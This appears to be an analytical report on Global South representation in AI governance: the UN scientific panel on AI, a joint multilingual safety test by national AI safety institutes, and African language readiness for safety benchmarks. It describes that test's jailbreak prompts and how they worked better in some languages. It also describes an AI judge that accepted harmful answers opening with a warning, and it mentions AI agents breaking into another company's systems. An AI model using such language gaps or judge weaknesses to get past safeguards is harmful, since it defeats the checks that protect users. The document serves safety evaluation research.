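| UN regional group | Members | Group of 77 | Low- or middle-income |
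|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 19 | 17 |

"Others" here means the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. The income count includes Ethiopia as a low-income country, although the World Bank temporarily left it unclassified that year. Without China's two members, the totals fall to 17 and 15. The poorest countries again have few seats, with one each for Burkina Faso, Uganda and Ethiopia.

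The UN panel is very different from the group that writes the International AI Safety Report, where one writer in 33 works for an institution in the Global South. The difference in power over the text is even larger. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda may comment on the Report's drafts, while the eight Africans on the UN panel are authors, because its members have full discretion over their own text.

Four of the panel's eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America: Rita Orji in Canada, Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zurich and Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg. So do the members from Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis. That leaves at most 13 of the 40 members who come from a Group of 77 country and do not work mainly at a university in Europe or North America. They make up about a third of the panel, still far more than on the Report.

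Members who have moved abroad can still bring useful knowledge of their home countries. Bissyandé, now in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, and people who grew up speaking a language that chatbots handle badly still know that language after they move. But they may know less about what a ministry at home can currently do than Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, or Vukosi Marivate, who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria.

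At least three panel members also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired it, and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. This overlap should help the two groups avoid duplicating work. It also means some of the same people influence which subjects both groups consider important.

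### Who builds AI and who can influence it

The panel's firmest figures are on where AI is developed. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China had 15 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91 percent of these models, so people at those firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

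These figures show how concentrated computing power is, but they give only a rough idea of the Global South's share. The panel does not break down the last 10 percent, which is split among Germany, Japan, Brazil and about 190 other countries. The Global South has between 15 and 25 percent if it includes China, and less than 10 percent, possibly almost nothing, if it does not.

The panel argues in section 2.4 that the "AI divide" concerns influence as well as access. If every nurse in Zambia could use a good chatbot, the country would have closed the gap in access, but a foreign company would still decide which languages the chatbot supports, which requests it refuses and whether it stays on the market. The panel says countries in this position risk "losing practical control" over "standards, safeguards and local fit".

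The panel divides the capacity to influence AI into infrastructure, talent, and the ability of governments to understand and regulate the technology. It cites UN trade officials, who found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. This covers some of what the International AI Safety Report left out when it dropped its section on the AI divide.

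However, neither figure measures influence directly, because a country can attend every meeting without changing anything, and a strategy may never be carried out. A better measure might be how often a developer changed a model because a government in the Global South asked it to. The panel does not report this, probably because nobody has collected the data.

Its suggested remedies include national and regional safety institutes, joint doctoral programmes, cheaper access to models, and coalitions of countries that pool data, money and computing power. A Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, might help pay for these. The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that local investment does not necessarily bring local control. A country's own firms can build data centres and still depend on NVIDIA's chips, Amazon's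 cloud services and OpenAI's models.

The objection to the fund is fair, but partial control is still worth having. As the panel points out, a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep sensitive data in the country, and the developer cannot take the model away. The ministry would still have to buy the chips from abroad.

Section 2.5 adds that AI's benefits depend on local institutions. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and saved thousands from blindness. This depended on an existing network of clinics that could treat the people it identified.

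### Languages

The panel covers language in sections 2.3 and 3.6. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of these languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for inclusion. This suggests that for many languages the obstacle is a lack of investment more than a lack of material. The panel also cites recent studies in which the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages was not narrowing.

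The panel's best example is Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In machine translations, "smallpox" has become "syphilis", and patients who had received intravenous antibiotics have been told that they had received intravenous insecticides. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes uses unless they have been adapted and tested for the language and culture concerned.

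The panel connects an AI system's poor performance in a language to unsafe medical care. The International AI Safety Report missed this connection, and the panel's conclusion depends on it.

The panel is less thorough about safety in the narrower sense. It says that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit how people use AI locally. It gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. But it gives no rates, so a regulator in Nairobi cannot tell how much worse the problem is in Swahili than in English.

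A world map in section 3.6 has the same limitation. It scores countries from 0.02 to 0.89 by how many datasets and models exist for their people's native languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The map measures only the supply of these resources, and speakers of a language with many datasets could still get poor answers from the chatbots they use.

### Jobs and the evidence from rich countries

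The panel acknowledges in section 3.3 that the economic evidence is weak, with most studies covering the United States, Europe, English-language uses, large firms and formal work. Policies based on these studies "may not generalize to where two thirds of the world's workers live". Research on Latin America suggests why, since the workers there whose jobs generative AI could affect tend to be urban, educated and formally employed.

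In the United States, employment has fallen by roughly 15 percent in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish studies found effects close to zero. The panel treats this difference as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects jobs. They may well do so, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations, so part of the difference could come from whom the researchers studied. Both countries are also rich, so the comparison cannot show how AI affects workers in countries where most have no contract.

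According to section 3.3, roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in kinds of job that had not existed in 1940. The executive summary changes this to "over 60% of jobs", gives the starting year as 1945, and doesn't mention that the figure is for the United States. Many officials will read only the summary, and some will think this happened everywhere.

### Harm, readiness and the missing gap

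For at least one harm, the panel cites a figure from the Global South itself. It is an estimate that in 11 countries there, people have used AI to turn images of 1.2 million children into sexualised deepfakes. The estimate shows that the harm is widespread in those countries. The panel gives no equivalent figure for richer countries alongside it, so the estimate doesn't establish that children in the 11 countries face more of this harm than children in richer ones.

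The panel claims in two places that the Global South faces greater danger, but the support for both claims is weak. In Section 2.2, the panel says the region is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has limited resilience and capacity to respond. The panel cites a dataset of stereotypes about people from different places, which does not measure resilience. In Section 3.4, the panel says the region is more exposed because it relies on foreign software, lacks resilience and has poor local data. For this, it cites an article on "AI colonialism", a paper on AI's water use and a report on critical minerals.

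Both claims are probably true, but the panel gives little evidence of weak defences against cyberattacks. The shortage of incident response teams in low-income countries, for instance, would have been much better evidence. A finance minister would struggle to use the panel's claim to argue for a bigger security budget.

The panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It adds in section 3.7 that the usual measures of capacity count inputs, such as investments and training programmes, but do not show whether people and institutions can use them. The panel found over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence that they work. It does not compare countries' institutional readiness.

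In Section 3.7, the panel also says that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including the tools, the setting and the users, rather than the model alone. This could help poorer countries a good deal. If evaluators followed this advice, they would have to test a health chatbot for Kampala with the people who use it there, rather than test it in English in California and call it safe.

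The panel's list of evidence gaps in section 4.1 surprisingly omits geography and language, although the panel says elsewhere that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. The seven gaps listed are productivity, labour markets, chemical and biological misuse, the environment, the supply chain, governance instruments, and effects on individuals and society. The panel calls these examples, so it has not denied that other gaps exist, but research funders may use the list to decide what to fund.

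The table applies the deletion test to the Preliminary Report. The test was meant to filter out incidental caveats, but almost every entry passes because the panel presents inequality between countries as a finding. Deleting a finding changes an assessment even if the finding lacks good evidence, so another column shows whether the panel measures the distribution between countries or only asserts it.

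| Subject | Deletion test | Measured or asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and models | Structural | Measured for the United States and China only |
| Influence over AI | Structural | Partly measured, through attendance and strategies |
| Language | Structural | Supply measured; harm shown by examples |
| Jobs | Structural | Measured in rich countries, with a warning about the rest |
| Sexualised deepfakes of children | Structural | Measured in 11 countries, with no comparison |
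| Vulnerability to misuse | Structural | Asserted |
| Environmental damage | Structural | Asserted, without figures by country |
| Institutional readiness | Structural | Mostly asserted |
| List of evidence gaps | Nothing to delete | Neither |

The panel's measurements of inequality are strongest for the production of AI and weakest for the harm AI causes. It has some figures on exposure to AI hazards, mostly from rich countries, and almost none on vulnerability to them.

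### What the South Centre asked for

In April 2026, while the panel was still drafting, the South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, published a list of requests in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026). Danish wrote in a personal capacity, so the requests are not an official position of the South Centre or its members. They are still a good test of the July text because they are much more specific than most calls for inclusion.

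| Request | What the panel did in July | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the fact that developing countries use AI in different conditions | Wrote at length about capacity and local conditions | Met |
| Estimate the value that companies take from the Global South's data | Gave no estimate | Not met |
| Find out who gains, who pays, and whether AI replaces workers | Called distribution the "unresolved core question" | Raised, not answered |
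| Assess access to models, especially frontier ones | Described concentration and restricted releases, without figures by country | Partly met |
| Review existing schemes for sharing AI's benefits | Mentioned the proposed Global Fund but reviewed no scheme | Not met |
| Analyse the building and financing of data centres | Gave large companies' spending and general conditions for investment | Partly met |
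| Develop indicators of access and benefit sharing | Said current measures of capacity are poor | Not met |
| Examine technology transfer and cooperation between developing countries | Suggested coalitions and joint doctorates | Partly met |
| Map the governance forums and who takes part | Listed forums and counted 118 absent countries | Partly met |
| Look for overlaps and conflicts, including within the UN | Called the rules fragmented, with no review of UN agencies | Mostly not met |

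The panel did best when Danish asked it to recognise a problem and worst when the request required a calculation. Timing partly explains this, because the paper came out on 16 April, about ten weeks before publication.

Other requests are hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate. Danish wants the panel to "advocate" for money to help developing countries take part in governance forums, but it is not allowed to prescribe policy. Estimating the monetary value of the Global South's data would probably require original research, and the panel is only allowed to review what others have published.

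That excuse is only partly valid, because the panel could have made a table of the governance forums and their members from public documents in a few days. A small foreign ministry could have used it to see which meetings it was missing and which of those might be worth the airfare.

### Who pays for the panel

The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to give money, and says that contributions should be public. The panel's secretariat names four donors, none of them a developing country: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without them.

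A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out how much was missing. The secretariat did not say how much each donor gave, whether it gave money or help in kind, or on what conditions. Nor did it publish the members' declarations of interest. The researchers stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. (Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.)

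In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN afterwards acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Some members also work for employers with an interest in the findings. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. They appear to include Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, the Ethiopian member, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. He holds one of the eight African seats, and Microsoft sells AI to African governments.

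None of this shows that a donor or an employer changed the text, and parts of it would be odd if one had. The panel says that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", a statement that a developer would be unlikely to choose to publish. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) discusses the panel's first thematic brief, which was about OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems.

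Influence over the choice of subjects would be harder to see. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth, in line with the research interests of some of its best-known members. This seems a little unfair, since the sections on language, children and human rights take up a good part of the text. But the panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects, so readers can't check whether members' interests influenced the ranking.

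Part of the remedy would be easy, because the UN required a declaration of interests from every candidate and could immediately publish the 40 it already holds. Even small financial contributions from a wider group of countries would also make it harder to dismiss the panel as funded by rich governments.

### Scientific credibility and political legitimacy

Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written before the Preliminary Report came out, argues that such a panel has to balance contact with governments against independence from them. Governments will act on its findings only if they think it understands their situation, which requires some contact. But too much contact would damage its credibility with scientists, who will trust the findings only if governments cannot distort them.

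Oweke compares the panel with the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For the climate reports, governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary line by line, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year without government review, which suits a technology that changes from month to month. But it has to invent its own procedures because the states that founded it could not agree on any.

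Developing countries wanted a panel more like the one on climate. According to Oweke, who used to negotiate for a bloc of 134 of them, they asked for a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Oweke says rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was on one side of these talks, but the account fits the resolution, which gives governments only two briefings a year.

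The Global South therefore gained seats for its experts, but its governments did not get the say they wanted. A small African state can object to a sentence in the climate panel's summary on the same terms as the United States, but on the AI panel it has to rely on one of the 40 members to raise the point. Most African states have no national among those members.

A good reason to accept this is that a right to object belongs to governments, which don't always speak for the people AI harms. The panel cites a study across 37 countries which found that language models rate countries more favourably when their governments control the media more tightly. Several governments would have liked to delete that sentence, and the climate panel's rules would have let them try.

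Publishing without slow outside review also has a drawback. Oweke says the panel's credibility will depend on rigorous methods for choosing evidence and checking drafts. The panel says it held over 60 virtual meetings and a three-day plenary before publication and will consult outside experts more widely afterward. A reviewer who checked the footnotes would probably have noticed the stereotype dataset, and someone from outside the United States might have asked whose jobs the 60 percent referred to.

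### Does membership change the content?

The strongest argument for a geographically diverse panel is that people from different places notice different things. This is difficult to test, but the UN panel's report can be compared with the International AI Safety Report. The two came out five months apart and drew on much of the same research. The UN panel has far more members from the Global South and wrote far more about it, including the medical mistranslations and the limits of economic evidence from rich countries.

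But the UN panel and the Report's team also had different remits. Governments told the panel to cover opportunities and impacts, and to inform a dialogue whose aims include closing digital divides. The Report's team had chosen to concentrate on frontier risks. Thirty-three writers from Oxford and Stanford might have produced something similar to the panel's work with the same mandate.

The footnotes are a better clue because they show members bringing in research they know at first hand. Tuka Alhanai, from the United Arab Emirates, led one of the studies the panel cites on African languages. Bilal Mateen, from Pakistan, led the research it cites on AI support for clinicians in Kenya. Without these two members, the panel might have cited other research or left the subjects out.

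However, the figure of more than 1,000 neglected but well-prepared languages comes from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, a Finn who works at Cambridge. Expertise seems to matter at least as much as nationality here. A panel with eight African computer vision specialists and no linguists might have written less about African languages than this one did.

Having eight African members did not prevent the omission in section 4.1 either. They may have raised it and lost the argument, or been busy with other chapters in a rushed three months. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and to show where members disagreed. Those records would show who asked for the Tigrinya example and whether anyone asked to add geography to the list of gaps.

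## Joint safety tests in several languages by national institutes

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report only review other people's research, but the Network runs its own tests. In early 2025 its members gave two models the same requests in ten languages and compared the answers, which let them measure whether safeguards work outside English.

### Who belongs to the Network

The Network has had the same ten members since 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

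The Network's members now aim to agree on sound ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. British officials justified this mostly by the need for public trust and wider adoption of AI, and said little about harm. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that the American institute would advocate for "U.S. interests" in the Network as well as for rigorous measurement.

Kenya is still the only African member. The member list in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026, has the same ten names, with none from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that the institutes' mandates also leave out AI systems that public bodies already use.

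Members don't all do the same work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three joint exercises the Network had published by October 2026. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore did all the documented work. In the second, the multilingual test, Kenya reviewed the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, a July 2025 test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

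Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three joint tests. Australia, France and South Korea, whose institutes, like Kenya's, helped design the agent test but didn't lead it, did run models. Money alone doesn't explain the difference, because there is no record of Canada running models either. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this role or had no alternative. But an institute that always works on answers from someone else's computers cannot easily repeat a test when a new model comes out, and Kenya has no documented right to do so.

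### How the multilingual test worked

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in detail. Singapore led it, with Japan as co-lead on the languages. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili (which the institutes call Kiswahili) and Telugu, a language of southern India. The test used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B in the results without saying which is which.

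The full set had 699 prompts, covering five types of harm:

- jailbreaking, which here covers getting around any instruction, not only safety training (251 prompts)
- privacy (148)
- intellectual property (100)
- violent crime (100)
- non-violent crime (100)

The institutes took the prompts from three existing collections. MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote 400 of them, and the jailbreaking prompts came from a collection by Meta. The other 48, all on privacy, came from a Japanese collection called AnswerCarefully. Each set included both harmless requests and requests meant to draw out harmful answers.

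Teams used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. The teams were told to leave ciphers, computer code, personal names and numerals unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless an official translation existed. Vij and colleagues report over 6,000 newly translated prompts, about the total for nine full sets (9 × 699 = 6,291). But the Canadian team translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, so the real total was probably nearer 5,000.

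Singapore then ran the prompts through both models. A third model, the "judge", assessed whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. These are separate questions because a model can answer safely without refusing. Human reviewers from the institutes answered the same two questions, and the published scores use the human ratings where the two differed.

### What the institutes found

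Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though no language fell more than about 10 to 15 percent below it. They were weaker in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with less digital text, so plentiful data did not fully prevent the gap. Averaged across languages, 85.1 percent of Model A's answers and 73.7 percent of Model B's were acceptable.

The models performed worst on jailbreaking and best on intellectual property. At least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

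The table shows how often the judge and the humans disagreed in each language, and one result from the institute that reviewed that language.

| Language | Reviewed by | Disagreement | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | One model failed 63.7% of jailbreaking prompts, against 26.3% in English |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
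| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | The models refused 44% and 23% of the MLCommons prompts |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | 21 answers were acceptable in English but not in Farsi |
| French | France | 8.3% | Scores were within about 1 point of English on average |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Swahili | Kenya | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points |
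| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | The models rarely answered fully in Cantonese |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less | Some answers drifted into Indonesian, English or Japanese |

Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Most results come from a single run, and a score based on *n* prompts has a margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share of acceptable answers. With 100 prompts and a score of 80 percent, the margin is about 8 points either way. The 31-point gap in Swahili is too large to explain this way, but some other gaps are tiny. Japan's team, for example, found that one model gave acceptable answers to 91.7 percent of the AnswerCarefully prompts in Japanese and 89.6 percent in English, a difference of one answer out of 48.

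The test also differed between languages. Cantonese and Farsi had no jailbreaking prompts, which were the hardest. If a model gave acceptable answers to 90 percent of ordinary prompts and 50 percent of jailbreaking ones (invented figures), it would score (448 × 0.9 + 251 × 0.5) ÷ 699, or 76 percent, on the full set, but 90 percent on a set without jailbreaking. Vij and colleagues say they may have left partly translated languages out of their overall figures for this reason. Comparing disagreement rates across languages requires the same caution, because jailbreaking prompts also caused most of the disagreements between the judge and humans in the languages where they were tested.

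A bigger problem is that the models often didn't answer in the language of the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42 percent entirely in Mandarin. Its "Cantonese" score is therefore useful for judging how it responds to Cantonese speakers, but provides little evidence of how safely it writes Cantonese.

Some Telugu answers had nothing to do with the question, and the reviewer marked many of these as harmless because they contained nothing dangerous. The Canadian team asked whether irrelevant answers might be more dangerous in real life than that label suggests. They surely can be when someone is asking about a medicine. A model can also get a good safety score because it understands a language too poorly to follow a harmful request, so the real gap between English and Telugu may be wider than the difference in scores.

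These results come from tests in early 2025, on models that were not new even then. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after the agent test in July of that year. According to the International AI Safety Report, developers have since made leading models harder to jailbreak, so the worst scores are probably the most out of date. The general pattern may have lasted longer, given the UN panel's evidence that the performance gap between languages was not closing, although performance is not the same as safety.

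### How "Hello" went wrong in Malay

Translation can change a result before the model has done anything. One harmless prompt from the jailbreaking set shows how.

1. The English prompt includes a request to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish.
2. The translator puts the whole prompt into Malay, including "Hello", which becomes "Helo". The instructions protected names and code, but not an ordinary word that has to stay in English for the task to make sense.
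3. The model looks for an English word to translate, finds "Helo", which isn't one, and refuses.
4. The judge and a human reviewer check the answer against a condition fixed in advance for that prompt. If the answer meets the condition, the jailbreak has worked. If not, the model passes.

Vij and colleagues don't give the score for this prompt. But if the model failed by producing the translation, its refusal counted as a pass, and a missing letter made it look safer and more cautious in Malay than in English. A reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell that the translator caused the difference.

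Other errors are harder to spot because the translation reads well. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". The request lost most of its bad intent, so we can learn little about the safeguards by comparing the two answers.

The AnswerCarefully prompts went through an extra translation step, from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second. In one case, a model garbled the name and school of the Japanese student in a prompt and declined to discuss private individuals, which would have been the right answer to a different question.

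A correctly translated prompt can also fail as a test because of local culture or law. One prompt tested whether the model respects copyright by asking for help with T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team had written the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so sharing the poem would have been legal. The team recommended that later exercises consider regional context when choosing prompts.

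### What the AI judge missed

An AI judge can score thousands of answers with little human work, which matters most to institutes with few staff. Overall, it disagreed with the humans more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages. Vij and colleagues conclude that an AI judge is a useful baseline but people still need to check its work.

The Japanese figures suggest that this assessment is too favourable. Japan's team published a full breakdown of the 800 answers that the two models gave to the 400 MLCommons prompts. Humans rated 111 of these answers unacceptable. The judge caught 52 and passed the other 59, so it missed 53 percent of the unacceptable answers. Yet it disagreed with the humans on only 59 of the 800 answers, or 7 percent, because most answers were acceptable and easy to agree on. A judge can therefore have a low disagreement rate and still miss most of the unacceptable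 answers.

The misses also change the scores. For one model, the humans accepted 80 percent of the answers and the judge accepted 90 percent. That difference is as large as many of the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure.

Japan's team thought the judge showed promise for screening, since it never flagged an answer that the humans had accepted. But a safety screening tool should err toward flagging too much, because false alarms only waste some of the reviewers' time, while reviewers never see the harmful answers that the tool misses.

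The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. It also missed refusals that didn't come at the start, which was a problem in Farsi, where a flat "no" can sound rude and the models tended to explain first and refuse later. In another case, the judge accepted an English story about a man called Caleb who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a similar Farsi story whose hero had an Afghan name. This single pair of stories doesn't prove a bias, but it is a good reason to test for one.

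The human scores also have problems. One person reviewed all the Telugu answers, and another reviewed all the Farsi ones. South Korea used four reviewers, who often disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict before giving theirs, which probably made them agree with it more often.

In Swahili, the AI judge and the Kenyan reviewers disagreed at most 5 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates in the test. This result looks doubtful because in the agent test a few months later, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 percent depending on the judge used, and Swahili was among the three worst languages, with Telugu and Hindi. The agent test had harder tasks and different judges, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, the first result does not prove that AI judges can be trusted in Swahili.

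### Whether the lessons lasted

Vij and colleagues conclude that prompts need rewriting for each language and culture, including the names and places in them, although their own translators were told to leave names unchanged. They say testers should try different judges and different instructions for them, and have people review borderline answers. They also recommend using more reviewers, hiding the judge's verdict from them, and running every test several times. The Malay team also suggested ending each prompt with a request to answer in Malay.

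The Network applied some of this quickly. In the agent test, the institutes compared several judges, and France tried a different set of instructions for them. Kenya's new tasks addressed the problem of literal translation better than any rule for translators could, because Kenyans wrote them about frauds that concern Kenya. But others controlled the framework these tasks were added to, and Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring guides.

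In February 2026 the members set out eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One was that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards "may work differently depending on where and how a system is used". The point is correct, and it is good that ten governments' institutes support it. But it comes with no advice on how to translate a prompt or check a judge, and none of the five open questions that follow concerns language.

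The Network published its first full guidance that July. In *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the guidance is meant to help outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. These evaluators most need to know what went wrong in the Malay and Telugu tests.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance from the Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), keeps the lessons that apply in any language. Evaluators should run several trials of each prompt, check the judge against human decisions on a representative sample, and consider using more than one judge. But the guidance gives no advice on translation, language or culture. It mentions languages only once, in its opening sentence, to say that AI is used across them. Its 27-entry bibliography does not include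 the Network's own multilingual test.

This is partly because the guidance covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards. The Network may deal with safeguards later, and members have said they will turn to agents next. But what a model can do also depends on the language, and translation can distort an exam question in the same way as a jailbreak prompt.

The guidance advises evaluators to check the judge on a representative sample of answers, which can hide a high error rate in one language. Suppose evaluators test a model in ten languages, with equal numbers of answers in each, and the judge is wrong 3 percent of the time in nine languages and 30 percent of the time in Telugu. A representative sample of all the answers would show an error rate of (9 × 3 + 30) ÷ 10, or 5.7 percent. Evaluators following the guidance would probably conclude that the judge was good enough.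 Adan and colleagues recommend checking judges separately in each language, which would add one sentence to the guidance and a fair amount of work for evaluators.

### Whose languages get tested

The multilingual test depends on language, and without it there would be no comparison to report. The July guidance mentions languages only once, and cutting that mention would change nothing. Of the three bodies, the Network has done the best work on language so far, but it largely left language out of the guidance, which is the document other evaluators are most likely to use.

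The test results apply to languages rather than countries. French is an official language in 27 countries, and most of its speakers did not grow up with it, but reviewers at the French institute judged all the French answers. Their results may not hold for someone in Dakar who writes French differently and lives under different laws. The institutes also did not examine whether any government could act on the findings.

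Vij and colleagues say they wanted languages with varying amounts of digital resources, and that the institutes had native speakers of each one. Choosing languages based on the available speakers is practical, since nobody can check answers in a language they don't read. It also means that Swahili was the only African language in the test, because Kenya was the only African member.

The tested languages did not include Hindi, Spanish, Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Urdu or Indonesian, although each has around 200 million speakers or more. Speakers of the first five make up a large part of the Global South's population. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) shows that the Network added Hindi in the agent test but dropped Cantonese and Malay. The 2024 pilot included a test in 14 languages, but that test measured general knowledge, not safety.

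Membership doesn't fully explain these gaps. Spanish and Portuguese are official languages of the European Union, which is a member, and Britain and France have many Arabic speakers. India isn't a member, but the test included Telugu because the Canadian institute had someone who could read it. Other institutes could have added Arabic or Bengali by hiring a few reviewers.

This improvement would cost little, but its benefit would be limited. Canada's reviewers knew Cantonese well, yet they applied Canadian copyright law to prompts written for Hong Kong. A Bengali speaker in London could tell the Network whether a model's answer made sense, but would be less likely to know which frauds are common in Dhaka or how Bangladeshi law treats them. To learn this, the Network would need people who work there and have enough say over the test to add their own prompts.

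## Which African languages can be tested for safety

Swahili was the only African language in the Network's joint test, although Africans speak more than 2,000 languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) examines which ones are good candidates for future safety benchmarks. The researchers belong to Masakhane, a community that develops language technology for Africa. MLCommons, the consortium that wrote most of the Network's prompts, supported the work with a grant.

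### Four factors and four classes

The researchers compared languages on four factors:

- **Resources:** how much text exists in Wikipedia and in large collections of web pages that developers use to train models, and whether services such as Google Translate support the language.
- **Policy:** whether at least one country where people speak the language has a national AI policy (12 of 54 African countries did, by the count they used).
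- **Benchmarks:** how well models translate the language, sort its sentences by topic and answer questions about a passage.
- **Speakers:** how many people speak it, as a rough measure of its importance to society.

They then sorted the languages in two steps. The first was a cut-off based on FLORES-200, a set of sentences that professional translators put into about 200 languages, 57 of them African. Any African language outside FLORES-200 went into the bottom class, because without a common benchmark nobody can compare it with the others. The one exception was Nigerian Pidgin, which has a very large number of speakers.

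In the second step, the researchers ranked the remaining 58 languages by the amount of text in FineWeb2 (one of the web collections), the quality of Google's Gemini model's translations, the number of speakers and whether a policy existed.

| Class | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, West Central Oromo |
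| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala, Bambara |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

Azime and colleagues say they prioritized translation, but they publish no weights, total scores or class boundaries, so nobody else can recalculate the ranking. Some placements are also odd. Kanuri and Tamasheq each appear twice because FLORES-200 has them in two scripts. Twi is classed as mostly ready, while Akan, the language that includes Twi, is classed as only emerging.

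Swahili and Wolof, the main language of Senegal, show how the factors work. The speaker and text figures below come from *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset by the same lead authors. The text figures are for MADLAD-400, another of the web collections, because the readiness report gives no exact FineWeb2 figures for the two languages.

| Factor | Swahili | Wolof |
|---|---|---|
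| Speakers | 71 to 106 million | 5 million |
| Text in MADLAD-400 | 2,400 MB | 5 MB |
| Sorting sentences by topic | Close to English | Among the lowest of 14 languages |
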